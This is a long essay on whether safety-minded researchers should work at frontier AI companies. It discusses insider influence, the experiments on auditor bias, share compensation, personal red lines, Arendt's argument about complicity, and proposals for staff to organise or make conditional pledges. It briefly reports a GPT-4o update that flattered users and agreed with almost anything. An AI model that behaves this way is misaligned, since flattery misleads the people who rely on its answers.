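Neither Hubinger nor Marks demanded anything specific from Anthropic, so the company had nothing to grant or refuse. They gave outsiders information. People can dismiss someone who resigns as bitter or out of touch, but that reply doesn't work against the head of a team who still has his job. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a letter from two years earlier in which 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Hubinger and Marks could evidently say much more, at least at Anthropic. No decision there can be confidently traced to their posts. Amodei published his call to slow down the same month, but he had already signed the July statement and had his own reasons.

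### Safety work that reached products

Public campaigns are a biased sample of insiders' influence because they leave out cases where a researcher persuades her manager privately. The best evidence of this private influence is in the products themselves.

Learning from human feedback is the largest example, and every major chatbot has used some form of it. Anthropic's researchers later developed constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the company trained Claude with it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters against helping anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with stronger protection for the trained model. Its testers could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, and that was sufficient under the company's policy, even though they had not shown that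 it was. The findings of safety staff therefore changed what customers received, although the changes required more computing power and led to some harmless questions being refused by mistake.

OpenAI's experience a month earlier was less encouraging. Some of its expert testers felt that the behaviour of an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. The testers were right, as the updated model flattered people and agreed with almost anything. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Only then did it say that it would treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch.

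These measures all had some commercial value. Customers want helpful models, a model that flatters users embarrasses the company that made it, and a company might not survive the scandal if its product helped someone make a biological weapon. Safety staff still mattered, because somebody had to invent the methods and notice the faults. But their success in these cases is weak evidence of what would happen if they asked for something that made the product worse or delayed it.

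### Which requests succeed

| Case | What staff wanted | Their leverage | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | An end to the contract and a ban on work for war | Over 4,000 signatures, at least a dozen resignations | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build weapons | Pledge removed in February 2025 |
| Gebru, 2020 | An account of why Google blocked a paper | One person's threat to leave | Google ended her employment, later revised its procedures | Google never reinstated her |
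| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Altman's return and a new board | Over 90% of staff, with jobs waiting at Microsoft | Both, within five days | Altman still in charge in late 2026 |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Promised computing power | A public promise without a penalty | Team reportedly went short | Team dissolved after ten months |
| Pentagon letter, February 2026 | No domestic surveillance or autonomous killing | Almost 900 signatures, plus a customer boycott at OpenAI | OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms | Too recent to judge |
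| Google letter, April 2026 | No classified military work | About 1,000 signatures in the end | Google signed anyway | No concession |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government help in building tools for a slowdown | Over 1,300 signatures, including executives' | Probably helped to make the idea respectable | Too recent to judge |
| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | No specific demand | Seniority and continued employment | Public confirmation of insiders' fears | Does not apply |

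Staff have done best when they asked a company to give up one contract or change one clause, when outsiders could see whether it had complied, and when it would have lost customers or many employees by refusing. They have done badly when they wanted resources that the company needed for its next model. Nobody in the table made a frontier company stop building something central to its business. OpenAI's staff won a major concession in 2023, but the board they won it from had few allies, and the company's largest investor backed the staff.

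A critic who advises engineers never to join a frontier company lists four things an insider would have to do to change its direction. She must win an influential position in a company already committed to speed, avoid adopting its outlook, push the whole organisation against its financial interests, and withstand the backlash long enough to make a difference. He thinks people have already tried this and failed because of the incentives.

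His conditions fit the failures well. Sutskever and Leike had influential positions and seem to have kept their own outlook, but they couldn't get the chips. Gebru had a senior post and an independent mind, but she did not keep her post through the backlash. Hubinger and Marks appear to meet every condition except the third, which nobody has yet seen them attempt.

The conditions fit Maven less well. Most of the petitioners had no influential position, and there were thousands of them, so Google could hardly punish them all. Their demand also conflicted with only a small part of the company's financial interests. The critic describes one person who wants to change a company's direction, which is much harder than joining colleagues to change one decision.

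Some invented figures illustrate how much harder it is to get a company to act against its interests than to win a narrow request backed by many colleagues. Suppose a new researcher has a 20% chance of reaching a position of influence, a 70% chance of keeping her own outlook if she does, a 20% chance of then getting the company to act against its interests, and a 50% chance of lasting long enough. The product is 1.4%. For the narrow request, the corresponding chances might be 50%, 90%, 50% and 80%, which give 18%. Even then, she can't claim the whole result, because most of her colleagues would have signed without her. When she estimates what she would add by joining, she should therefore give influence little weight compared with her research, unless she is senior enough for others to follow her.

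That place may also be getting smaller. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan in May that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry and making internal resistance harder. As AI systems take over more of the work, L falls, because a company loses less when people leave. An employee who saves her influence for a later, more dangerous model could find that the company no longer needs her to build it.

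## Setting terms before joining and keeping one's judgement

A researcher has the most bargaining power just before she signs. The company has chosen her, she has other offers, and she doesn't yet own shares that she would lose by leaving. She also still sees the company as an outsider does. After a year there she may have a higher opinion of it, either because she has learned things that outsiders don't know or because the job has changed her, and she will find it hard to tell which. It therefore makes sense to settle her terms and write down her doubts before she signs.

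### How the job can change her

James Thomson was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) writes that officials there who doubted the war feared that objecting too often would use up their "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. They gave way on one issue in order to be heard on a later one, and the same reasoning applied when the later one came up. This reasoning also kept them from resigning.

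Their colleagues made dissent comfortable. George Ball, a senior diplomat, became the in-house devil's advocate, whom the others asked to speak every so often. This let him feel he had fought for what was right and let the others feel they had heard the other side, but the escalation went on. Thomson admits he enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove". He also concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet.

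The White House also used its doubters to calm critics of the war. One of them, a colleague of Thomson's, spent three quarters of his working time on public relations. This is only one insider's recollection, but a safety researcher could use it to check her own role. If she spends more time explaining the company to worried outsiders than arguing with its managers, the company may be using her in the same way.

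Colleagues can strongly influence a researcher even when nobody is trying to win her over. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. 92% went up to the maximum voltage after watching someone else do so, but only 10% did after watching several people refuse. No job at an AI company closely resembles this, but an employee there mostly sees people who have decided to stay, because those who refused have left.

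Secrecy makes this worse. She can't tell her old friends the facts that trouble her most, so only colleagues can check her reasoning about them. Friends who criticise the company without knowing those facts may start to seem naive to her, even when they are right.

### Experiments on auditors and advisers

American companies choose and pay the auditors who check their books, much as AI companies pay the people who test their models. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most auditors who favour a client don't realise it. The pressures build up gradually, in a process the researchers call moral seduction, and the auditors go on thinking their critics exaggerate.

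*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports a test of part of this idea on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases on which the accounting rules were unclear. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the employer made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned bias and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after auditing Enron.

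In a second experiment, 112 paid volunteers played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of an invented company. Eight professors had valued it at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned extra money if it came close to the professors' figure. Sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

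Agents paid a fixed fee were not significantly less biased than agents who earned more when their clients did well. In a third experiment, agents who had chatted with their clients were not significantly more biased than agents who had never met them. Working for one side seems to have been enough to bias them. If the same holds at an AI company, a researcher who refuses her shares may still lose some of her independence. However, each group had only about nine agents, so a real effect of pay could easily have gone unnoticed. The agents also stood to gain a few dollars, while shares in an AI company can be worth millions.

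Some older findings in this field have held up poorly. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues reported that people bargaining over a lawsuit reached agreement less often if they knew which side they were on before they read the case. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favoured no effect. They still called the replication a success, though a sceptic could reasonably call it a failure.

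The most useful experiments for a job applicant are newer and larger. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, recruited more than 9,000 people online to recommend one of two products to a client. Each adviser saw a clue to the quality of one product and learned which product would earn them a 15-cent commission. In one experiment, the clue conflicted with the commission for 213 advisers. Among them, 79% of those who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid it, compared with 62% of those who saw the clue first.

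When advisers could choose the order, about 30% would give up a third of their commission to see the clue first and so protect their judgement, while 41% would give up as much to see the commission first. When the experimenters gave advisers the order they hadn't asked for, those who had wanted to protect their judgement behaved no better than the rest.

Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) plan to test at least 300 people by February 2027 in a laboratory replication, also titled *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* They expect this sample to be large enough to check the effect of the order, but too small to check the findings about people's preferences.

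An applicant's salary and shares play the same role as the advisers' commission. She can follow the advisers who did better by writing down what she thinks of the company, and what would change her mind, before she asks about pay. She should then give the note to a friend so that she can't quietly revise it when the offer arrives.

### Salary and shares

One reader of Joe Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic estimated that the company offers mid-level engineers about $550,000 a year, and much of that comes in shares. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any unvested ones when they leave. Jacob Coxon still had unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic. The shares also give an employee a financial stake in safety decisions. If she holds $4 million worth and delaying a release would lower the price by 5%, successfully arguing for the delay would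 cost her $200,000.

Another reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares, given that his work might one day lead him to conclude that a model wasn't safe to release. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, especially if the company ever had to consider dropping out of the race. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually, and he wanted to be able to give money away, help his family, pay for his own projects and change careers freely. He decided to take the shares for now and perhaps give them up later.

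He was also unsure what would happen if every safety researcher refused shares. Their jobs would then pay far less than capabilities jobs, and a strong researcher who cares about both safety and money might choose capabilities. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same total in cash. That looks like the best arrangement because it removes their stake in the share price without penalising them for doing safety work, and an applicant can at least ask for it. Cash doesn't remove every conflict, though, because, as Carlsmith pointed out, someone on a good salary may also be reluctant to annoy people.

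An Anthropic employee who holds shares told the same critics that the shares' value hardly affected his decisions. He said he couldn't remember ever thinking about it when he argued for something that would cost the company money. He thought he was biased in other ways, by his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, his fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. His list fits the auditing experiments, in which working for one side mattered more than the form of payment. But one critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the buyers' agents, who were wrong by millions, are evidence for that.

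Some employees pledge their shares to charity. One, who had signed a legally binding promise to give away half, said that Anthropic matched early employees' gifts three to one on up to half their shares, and later employees' gifts one to one on up to a quarter. A pledge shows that someone isn't working there for the money, but it can increase her interest in the share price. Suppose an early employee with $4 million in shares pledges half, and the company adds $6 million in shares. If a delay then lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $100,000 and her charities lose $400,000. If she cares about those charities as much as about herself, she has more to lose from a delay than she did before the pledge.

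Selling the shares works better. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so once any restrictions on sales end, its staff can sell on a fixed schedule and put the money into something unrelated to AI. They can't sell shares that haven't vested, so the best protection there is probably to live as though those shares were worthless. Carlsmith plans to do roughly this, so that he stays comfortable enough to leave Anthropic even if its shares and the rest of the AI industry lose value.

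### What the contract should say

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, such as the document that describes how Claude should behave. He can write about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear he speaks only for himself. He keeps the company's press staff informed of his plans, but they can't veto them. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

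These are good terms, and an applicant with less of a reputation may not get them. They still leave the company in control of what Carlsmith says about the subject he can tell readers most about. He had also published his main opinions before he joined, which is a protection anyone can copy. He didn't promise to keep those opinions, since he might learn something at Anthropic that ought to change his mind. But his readers will be able to see how far he has moved and ask him why.

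The terms for leaving matter as much as the terms for working. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, had meant to leave fairly quietly to avoid causing trouble for those who stayed. He writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the agreement destroyed what trust he had left. OpenAI had kept it secret from current staff and refused to negotiate, and millions of dollars could be at stake. Saunders also saw that the terms could weaken safety work. If a member of OpenAI's safety advisory group disagreed with the company's leaders, the company could dismiss her and then use her shares to stop her from telling the public or the government why.

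After the story came out, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested shares. In July 2024 Anthropic said that it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements, that people who had signed an agreement containing them could say so, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

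Both companies changed their terms under pressure, and a company can change them back. An applicant should therefore ask to see the papers she would have to sign on leaving, and for a clause stating that her vested shares don't depend on signing them. She should also ask whether former employees can sell shares on the same terms as current ones. If she asks before turning down her other offers, she can take a refusal to show her the papers into account when choosing between them.

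California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and no contract can remove that protection. A frontier developer may not forbid them to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The same protection applies to reports that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

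Employees can take such reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A tester who warns the authorities privately has good legal protection. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, so if she wants to warn the public, she depends mostly on what she negotiated. The law also may not cover an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a danger, because assessing risk isn't part of the job. Such an engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, and building a dangerous model may break no law.

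### Red lines and outside judges

Saunders lists eight principles for people caught up in the race to build AI as capable as humans. Most of them concern companies and governments, which should seek broad and legitimate authority for dangerous decisions and impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. They should also know how close their rivals are, judge how bad it would be if a rival won, and seriously try alternatives to racing. They should not give power to people who can't be held accountable.

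The other two principles suit an individual just as well. The first is to write down in advance the conditions under which one would stop and a plan for doing so. The second is to notice when one can no longer live up to one's own principles. His warning signs include losing access to important information, being cut off from power, and watching bad decisions go uncorrected. When they appear, he thinks "the safest default option is to just leave". This default helps because someone in the effectiveness trap always has a reason to wait, and now she needs a good reason to stay.

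In *Debate*, Ben Pace and Lawrence Chan discuss how someone might hold herself to such a plan. They assigned the sides at random, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Pace had to argue that working for a company that advances AI capabilities can be ethical, and Chan that it can't. Even so, Pace conceded that most well-meaning people shouldn't trust themselves to withstand the pressures inside such a company.

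Pace suggested that a new employee could publish her red lines before joining and appoint a board of three outsiders: himself, Chan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. She would meet them every quarter and resign if any two of them told her to. If a company refused to hire someone on these terms, he would take that as a sign that nobody could work there ethically.

Chan argued in his opening statement, before Pace suggested the board, that "trip wires are pretty fake". He said that very few people make such explicit commitments, and that few of those who do will keep them, because it is always tempting to wait for the next chance. He added that companies tend to hire agreeable people, who are the least likely to make a scene, and that some ideas, such as pausing AI, become unthinkable inside a company. When they discussed the board, Chan doubted that people would agree to it,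 or that a company would hire them if they did. But he said that the disagreement was testable and that someone should test it.

Nobody seems to have done so yet, but other evidence gives Chan some support. In one experiment, 77% of 149 people complied with an experimenter's unethical request, 14% refused and 9% reported him. Of 138 others asked to predict what they would do, only 4% thought they would comply. People overestimate how brave they will be. The participants had made no commitment beforehand, though, so the experiment shows why someone might need a tripwire but not whether one would work.

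A board helps because it takes the decision away from the person under pressure. Suppose each of three outsiders has a 70% chance of recognising when she should leave, and a 20% chance of telling her to leave when she should stay. If they decide independently, a majority will be right 78% of the time when she should leave, and wrong only 10% of the time when she should stay. Three friends from the same small field won't decide independently, so she might do better to choose one member from another field, such as a doctor or a judge.

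Secrecy is a bigger problem for the board. She may not be legally allowed to tell its members the facts that ought to make her leave. She could ask the company for permission to tell them whether a red line has been crossed, without giving details. If it refuses, she should base as many red lines as she can on things outsiders can see.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has raised a different difficulty. Speaking for himself, he said he couldn't "draw a line in the sand" at a particular level of capability where a company should stop. Clear signs that a powerful model meant harm would be enough for him to favour stopping. In less clear cases, he would want to know what stopping would achieve, which depends on politics at the time. A researcher could say much the same about resigning. Her red lines therefore work best when they cover how the company treats her and whether it keeps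 its promises, because these are easier to judge than how dangerous a model is. She can take other concerns to her board.

### A sample set

In an imaginary example, an alignment researcher starts at a company on 11 January 2027. The company has promised her team a fixed amount of computing power and says it will publish a risk report for every frontier model.

| Vague version | Observable version | What she will do |
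|---|---|---|
| "I'll leave if they stop taking safety seriously." | The company releases a frontier model in 2027 and hasn't published its risk report 30 days later. | Resign within 60 days of the release. |
| "I won't work on capabilities." | Her weekly log for 1 April to 30 June 2027 shows more than a quarter of her hours going to work that makes models more powerful or easier to sell. | Ask for a change in writing by 15 July. Resign by 31 October if the next quarter is no better. |
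| "My team needs proper resources." | By 30 June 2027 the team has received less than 80% of the computing power it should have had by then. | Object in writing that week. Resign on 30 September if the team is still short. |
| "I won't mislead the public." | A safety report published in 2027 carries her name and omits a failed test that she had reported in writing. | Withdraw her name the same day. Resign if the company hasn't corrected the report within 30 days. |
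| "I must be free to speak." | At any time before 11 January 2028, the company asks her to promise not to criticise it, or blocks a statement that her contract allows. | Refuse at once. Resign within 30 days if it insists. |

Each vague version would fail because it doesn't come true on any particular day. OpenAI's safety staff could have quickly checked whether the promised chips had arrived, but they could have argued for months about whether the company was still taking safety seriously.

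She also needs a rule for changing her red lines. She might let herself tighten one at any time, but relax one only if two members of her board agree and she has waited 30 days. The whole set could expire on 11 January 2028, and she would leave then unless she had persuaded the board that she should stay for another year.

Even good red lines can backfire. *Mis-Nudging Morality* reports four experiments on a measure that people expected to stop others from paying themselves too much. Participants took a fair amount on average without the measure, but more when it was in place. A researcher with five red lines might similarly come to feel that anything short of them is acceptable. Her board should therefore also ask her every quarter what she has agreed to since they last met that she would have refused before joining.

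## Staying out, and what abstaining costs

Red lines and outside boards help a researcher only if she can still tell when she is making a compromise. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who fled Germany in 1933, doubted that many people inside a bad organisation could still notice their compromises. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964, republished by *The Montréal Review* in 2023), she wrote that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil".

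### Arendt's case for refusing

Arendt was answering Germans who said after the war that they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. They accused people who withdrew of thinking only of their own precious souls. Arendt replied that the persecution of the Jews had advanced by small steps, and that officials accepted each one because they thought refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse could happen. She believed totalitarian governments deliberately use lesser evils to condition officials and the public to accept evil itself.

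She also argues that while a child obeys, an adult who "obeys" an organisation is really supporting it, because no leader can do anything without other people's help. She would therefore ask an official why he had supported the regime, not why he had obeyed it. If he answered that he was only a replaceable cog, she would ask why he had become a cog, or remained one.

On this view, doing harmless work is not enough by itself to justify working for an organisation. Sofia Liguori used machine learning at Google DeepMind to help electricity grids route power efficiently. She resigned in October 2026 because she considered the company complicit in a genocide in Gaza. (Israel denies committing genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is used to harm civilians.) According to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she thought she worked in a "good" area of the company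 but could not honestly keep promoting its message of building AI for humanity's benefit. A safety researcher with a blameless project is in a similar position if she thinks the company as a whole is doing wrong.

Arendt applied most of her argument only to totalitarian governments. Other dictatorships may leave private life and non-political work alone, and their crimes still look like exceptions. A frontier AI company is much further from totalitarian government. It operates lawfully and doesn't intend to kill anyone, and its employees can leave without risking their lives. But in one respect the researcher has less excuse than many of Hitler's civil servants, because she would be choosing to apply for a job they already had when he took power.

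In *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2022), the legal philosopher David Luban tests Arendt's warning against the cases of two lawyers who kept their posts in the Third Reich. He sees a similar dilemma today but claims no moral equivalence. Bernhard Lösener, the Interior Ministry's specialist on Jewish affairs, helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 and fought for clauses that reduced the number of people the laws covered. Helmuth James von Moltke worked in military intelligence, where he argued against war crimes even when he stood alone against 25 others. Luban concludes that both men saved lives and that neither lost his moral judgement in the way Arendt predicted, although Lösener was a convinced Nazi who deceived himself about a good deal.

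Luban therefore finds Arendt too stark, but he sets conditions for staying. The person must keep trying to do some good or prevent some definite harm, and needs allies, or at least silent sympathisers, to have any freedom to act. Without them, she takes part in a wrong she can't reduce and ought to leave. He also suspects that speaking up helped both men keep their judgement, because open dissent makes it embarrassing to back down later.

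Two remarkable men show that it is possible to stay without being corrupted, but not that it is likely. People who stay may also be misjudged by outsiders, as even Moltke was. Friedrich Reck, a conservative who loathed Hitler, wrote in his diary in July 1944 that Moltke and his kind had covered for the regime for years. Reck almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's efforts to prevent atrocities. Outsiders could misjudge a safety researcher in the same way if she objected only in private meetings.

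### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

Critics of refusal say that people who abstain protect their own purity and leave others to suffer the consequences, which was also Hoederer's complaint against Hugo. Arendt knew this objection, and knew that her opponents called refusal "germ-proof moralism". She concedes part of it in her account of the Germans who refused. They did not expect to improve the world, but they decided that they couldn't go on living with themselves after doing certain things.

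Arendt adds that such people chose to die rather than kill when the regime tried to force them to take part, so their refusal was hardly self-absorbed. She also thought they had kept the habit of judging for themselves, while many respectable citizens exchanged one set of values for another. That habit benefits others too, because if an entire profession comes to regard a reckless project as normal, the public needs some experts who still see it as reckless.

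Arendt's defence of people who withdrew depends, though, on their being powerless. She thought that nobody can be responsible for the state of the world without at least some political power. A machine-learning researcher in a democracy has some. She can test models, advise legislators or speak to journalists, and they may listen because of her expertise. Arendt's argument gives her a reason to stay out of the company, but it doesn't excuse her if she does nothing else about a danger she puts at one in ten.

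The charge of purity is therefore strongest against someone who refuses quietly, does nothing else, and would have saved lives by joining. It is weaker against someone who does useful work elsewhere, and weaker still if her refusal helps persuade others. Arendt thought refusal could be a powerful weapon, and asked her readers to imagine what would happen to a dictatorship if enough people withdrew their support, even without rebelling.

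### Holly Elmore's change of mind

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US once thought that, on balance, safety-minded people should try to get jobs at OpenAI. That was in 2016, when the company was small, professed to care about safety, and still seemed to have a culture open to influence.

Elmore (2025) changed her mind around the time of ChatGPT's release. By then the companies had a method that worked, an extremely valuable product and a race to win. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she says that staff who cared about safety had already lost the power to get anything that didn't also suit the company. Over the next two years she became convinced that OpenAI regarded its safety teams as expendable, and she saw Anthropic going the same way. She advised people at frontier companies to quit.

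Elmore thinks the greatest harm happens outside the companies, because people who work for them, hope to, or have friends there keep quiet about the danger. Some have signed confidentiality agreements, and others want to stay employable or trust their friends' judgement. She believes these people would achieve more by speaking out and building pressure for regulation.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to her, called the advice overstated and probably harmful if people took it literally. The inevitable corruption she described didn't match his impression of the people involved. He thought the pressure to keep quiet was greater for people who want jobs in AI policy, and that it gave some researchers, but not all, a reason to keep their distance. He also thought a company job could make people listen, and that a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had much less effect on public debate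 if an unaffiliated group had written it.

They disagreed more deeply about what could still work. Elmore thinks an international agreement is achievable but alignment is not, and points out that countries have signed nonproliferation treaties before. Cotton-Barratt thought a halt to AI research would be harder to agree on than any of those treaties because AI is so commercially valuable, though he could imagine a scientific consensus, public alarm or better tools for cooperation changing that. He made no claim about how hard alignment is.

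Events since then have partly supported both Cotton-Barratt and Elmore. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks criticised the race while working at Anthropic, and their jobs made people pay attention, as Cotton-Barratt would expect. But both are senior, and Elmore's worry is about people who stay silent in the hope of being hired. That is much harder to check, because their silence leaves no public record.

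Another reader, Jason, pointed out that across a whole group, people must influence others as much as others influence them, though almost everyone believes they influence others more. A newcomer to a company of several thousand people should probably expect to have less influence than average.

### If many people refused together

Jason also asked Elmore what would happen if safety-minded staff left the companies all at once. She expected almost no change at the companies, but thought the safety movement outside would become clearer and more effective. Somebody then asked why the companies paid these people so much if they contributed so little. Another reader suggested that the staff might be helping to build profitable products without making the companies any safer. If so, a boycott could hurt the companies by depriving them of work they value.

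The case for a labour boycott rests on how few people can do this work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small pool of elite researchers who can choose between companies and get extraordinary pay. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best researchers threatened to walk out. He also thinks researchers should act soon, because AI could start making them obsolete as early as 2027.

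American law would help them somewhat. It protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, even without a recognised union. A company may not fire people for striking over working conditions, though it can replace them during the strike. Strikes over other matters have no such protection. Alexander suggests starting with recursive self-improvement, since it would automate the researchers' own jobs, which makes it a workplace issue.

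Staff may also be able to make agreements that their employers can't. Executives at the leading companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree to pause, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Alexander says deals between unions attract less scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a model whose workings were harder to monitor, because Anthropic would otherwise build one first. Those researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike rather than build such a model. If so, both groups could refuse, and neither company would fall behind the other. Alexander admits that this example may be on the edge of legality, and that other companies, such as Meta, could still go ahead.

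Some employees have begun to organise. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, staff at several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports those who want to organise. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as the rebellion's leaders. Liguori, who spent a year organising at DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop work after Google's Pentagon deal in April. When she left, she said that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike.

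Alexander wants worried staff to stay and organise. He opposes a general call to quit, which he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, survival may depend on having careful people at the leading companies, and a successful call to quit would remove them.

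The fear is reasonable. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and all of them leave. The company needs six months to replace them and loses a fifth of its research output in the meantime. The boycott delays the company by about five weeks and leaves it with 1,000 researchers who aren't worried. They might disclose fewer accidents and object to fewer risky releases. The delay would be worth this only if governments used it well, or if the 200 achieved more outside the company.

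The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are an imperfect test of the fear that only the careful would leave. Fortune (2024) lists eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so they changed employers rather than boycotting the industry. OpenAI's later release of Astra fits the fear, but its pauses in training suggest that the company kept some of its caution.

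Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may fail and that somebody should prepare for that. He considers this Alexander's strongest point, but doubts that it is a reason for a few more people not to resign. Some people can prepare for failure inside the companies while others campaign outside, and he thinks moderate calls to stop probably help both groups.

In his debate with Lawrence Chan, Ben Pace considered people who stay in an organisation they oppose just to keep some power there, with no definite plan for doing good. He said that if half of all Nazis had opposed Nazism but stayed to provide internal opposition, that would obviously have been the wrong choice. He proposed that such opponents follow a policy that keeps their combined contribution below 5% of the organisation's resources. Even then, he guessed that nobody should stay for this reason where the risk is extinction. He treated people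 with a concrete way of preventing the catastrophe as a separate case.

At a company with 5,000 equally productive employees, the limit would be 250 people. If each opponent were an elite researcher who contributed as much as ten ordinary employees, about 26 would reach it. Pace didn't derive the 5% figure, and opponents who keep their views private can't count one another. The rule limits how much opponents help the organisation, but it also limits how effectively they could strike, because a small group has less bargaining power. About 5% of Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven, and they ended one contract. OpenAI's staff needed more than 90% to overturn a board decision.

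A conditional pledge might avoid some of these problems. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that each researcher promise to stop capabilities work for K months if at least N employees at every frontier company make the same promise, so nobody would have to stop alone. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and would keep the signers' names secret until the condition was met. People who stopped could still come to work and do only safety research, so the companies need not lose their most careful staff.

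The proposal still has serious practical problems. Its author knows of no risk-free way to check where people work without alerting their employers. Researchers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. One reader estimated that the less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would require people at xAI to join too.

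### A rule for everyone

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tests the race argument by asking what would happen if everybody adopted it. A careful company says that powerful AI is dangerous, that the company itself can be trusted, and that it should therefore build powerful AI first. Any rival company or government can say the same, and probably believes it. If they all act on this argument, they create the race that the careful company said it feared.

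Buterin borrows a distinction from Alexander's own earlier essays. Some methods, such as honest debate, work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, while others, such as violence, work equally well for both. Building AI faster seems to be the second kind, since computer chips help a reckless developer as much as a careful one.

Refusal does better on this test, but a rule that only worried people must refuse lets everyone else keep building. A stricter rule that forbids anyone to impose a risk of catastrophe on the public without its consent would stop unworried people too, but only if they admitted that the risk existed. The test therefore counts more clearly against the race argument than for individual refusal.

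The conditional pledge is easier to justify. If everybody adopts it, the condition is met and everybody stops. If few people do, nothing happens and the careful employees stay in their jobs. But people could sign it to ease their consciences, expecting never to have to act on it.

### What people do outside

Researchers who refuse a job at a frontier company would give up less if there were plenty of good work elsewhere. Chan thought there was, and that METR and similar groups struggled to hire largely because the companies paid so much more. Pace guessed very roughly that the companies employed 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and he did not think independent organisations had room for that many. He expected most of those who left to "go home", meaning they would join another technology company or a trading firm at 50 to 100% of their old pay. The companies have grown a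 lot since that debate, so his headcounts are probably too low now, and a mass departure could still overwhelm the independent organisations.

More money has since become available. In an open letter in October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) grants that insiders have far more information and resources, but says their safety work isn't slowing the race enough. He offers an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. It is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. At $400,000 a year each, that sum could pay for 100 researchers for five years, though computing power would use up much of it. LawZero has no shareholders, but it would depend on continued government funding.

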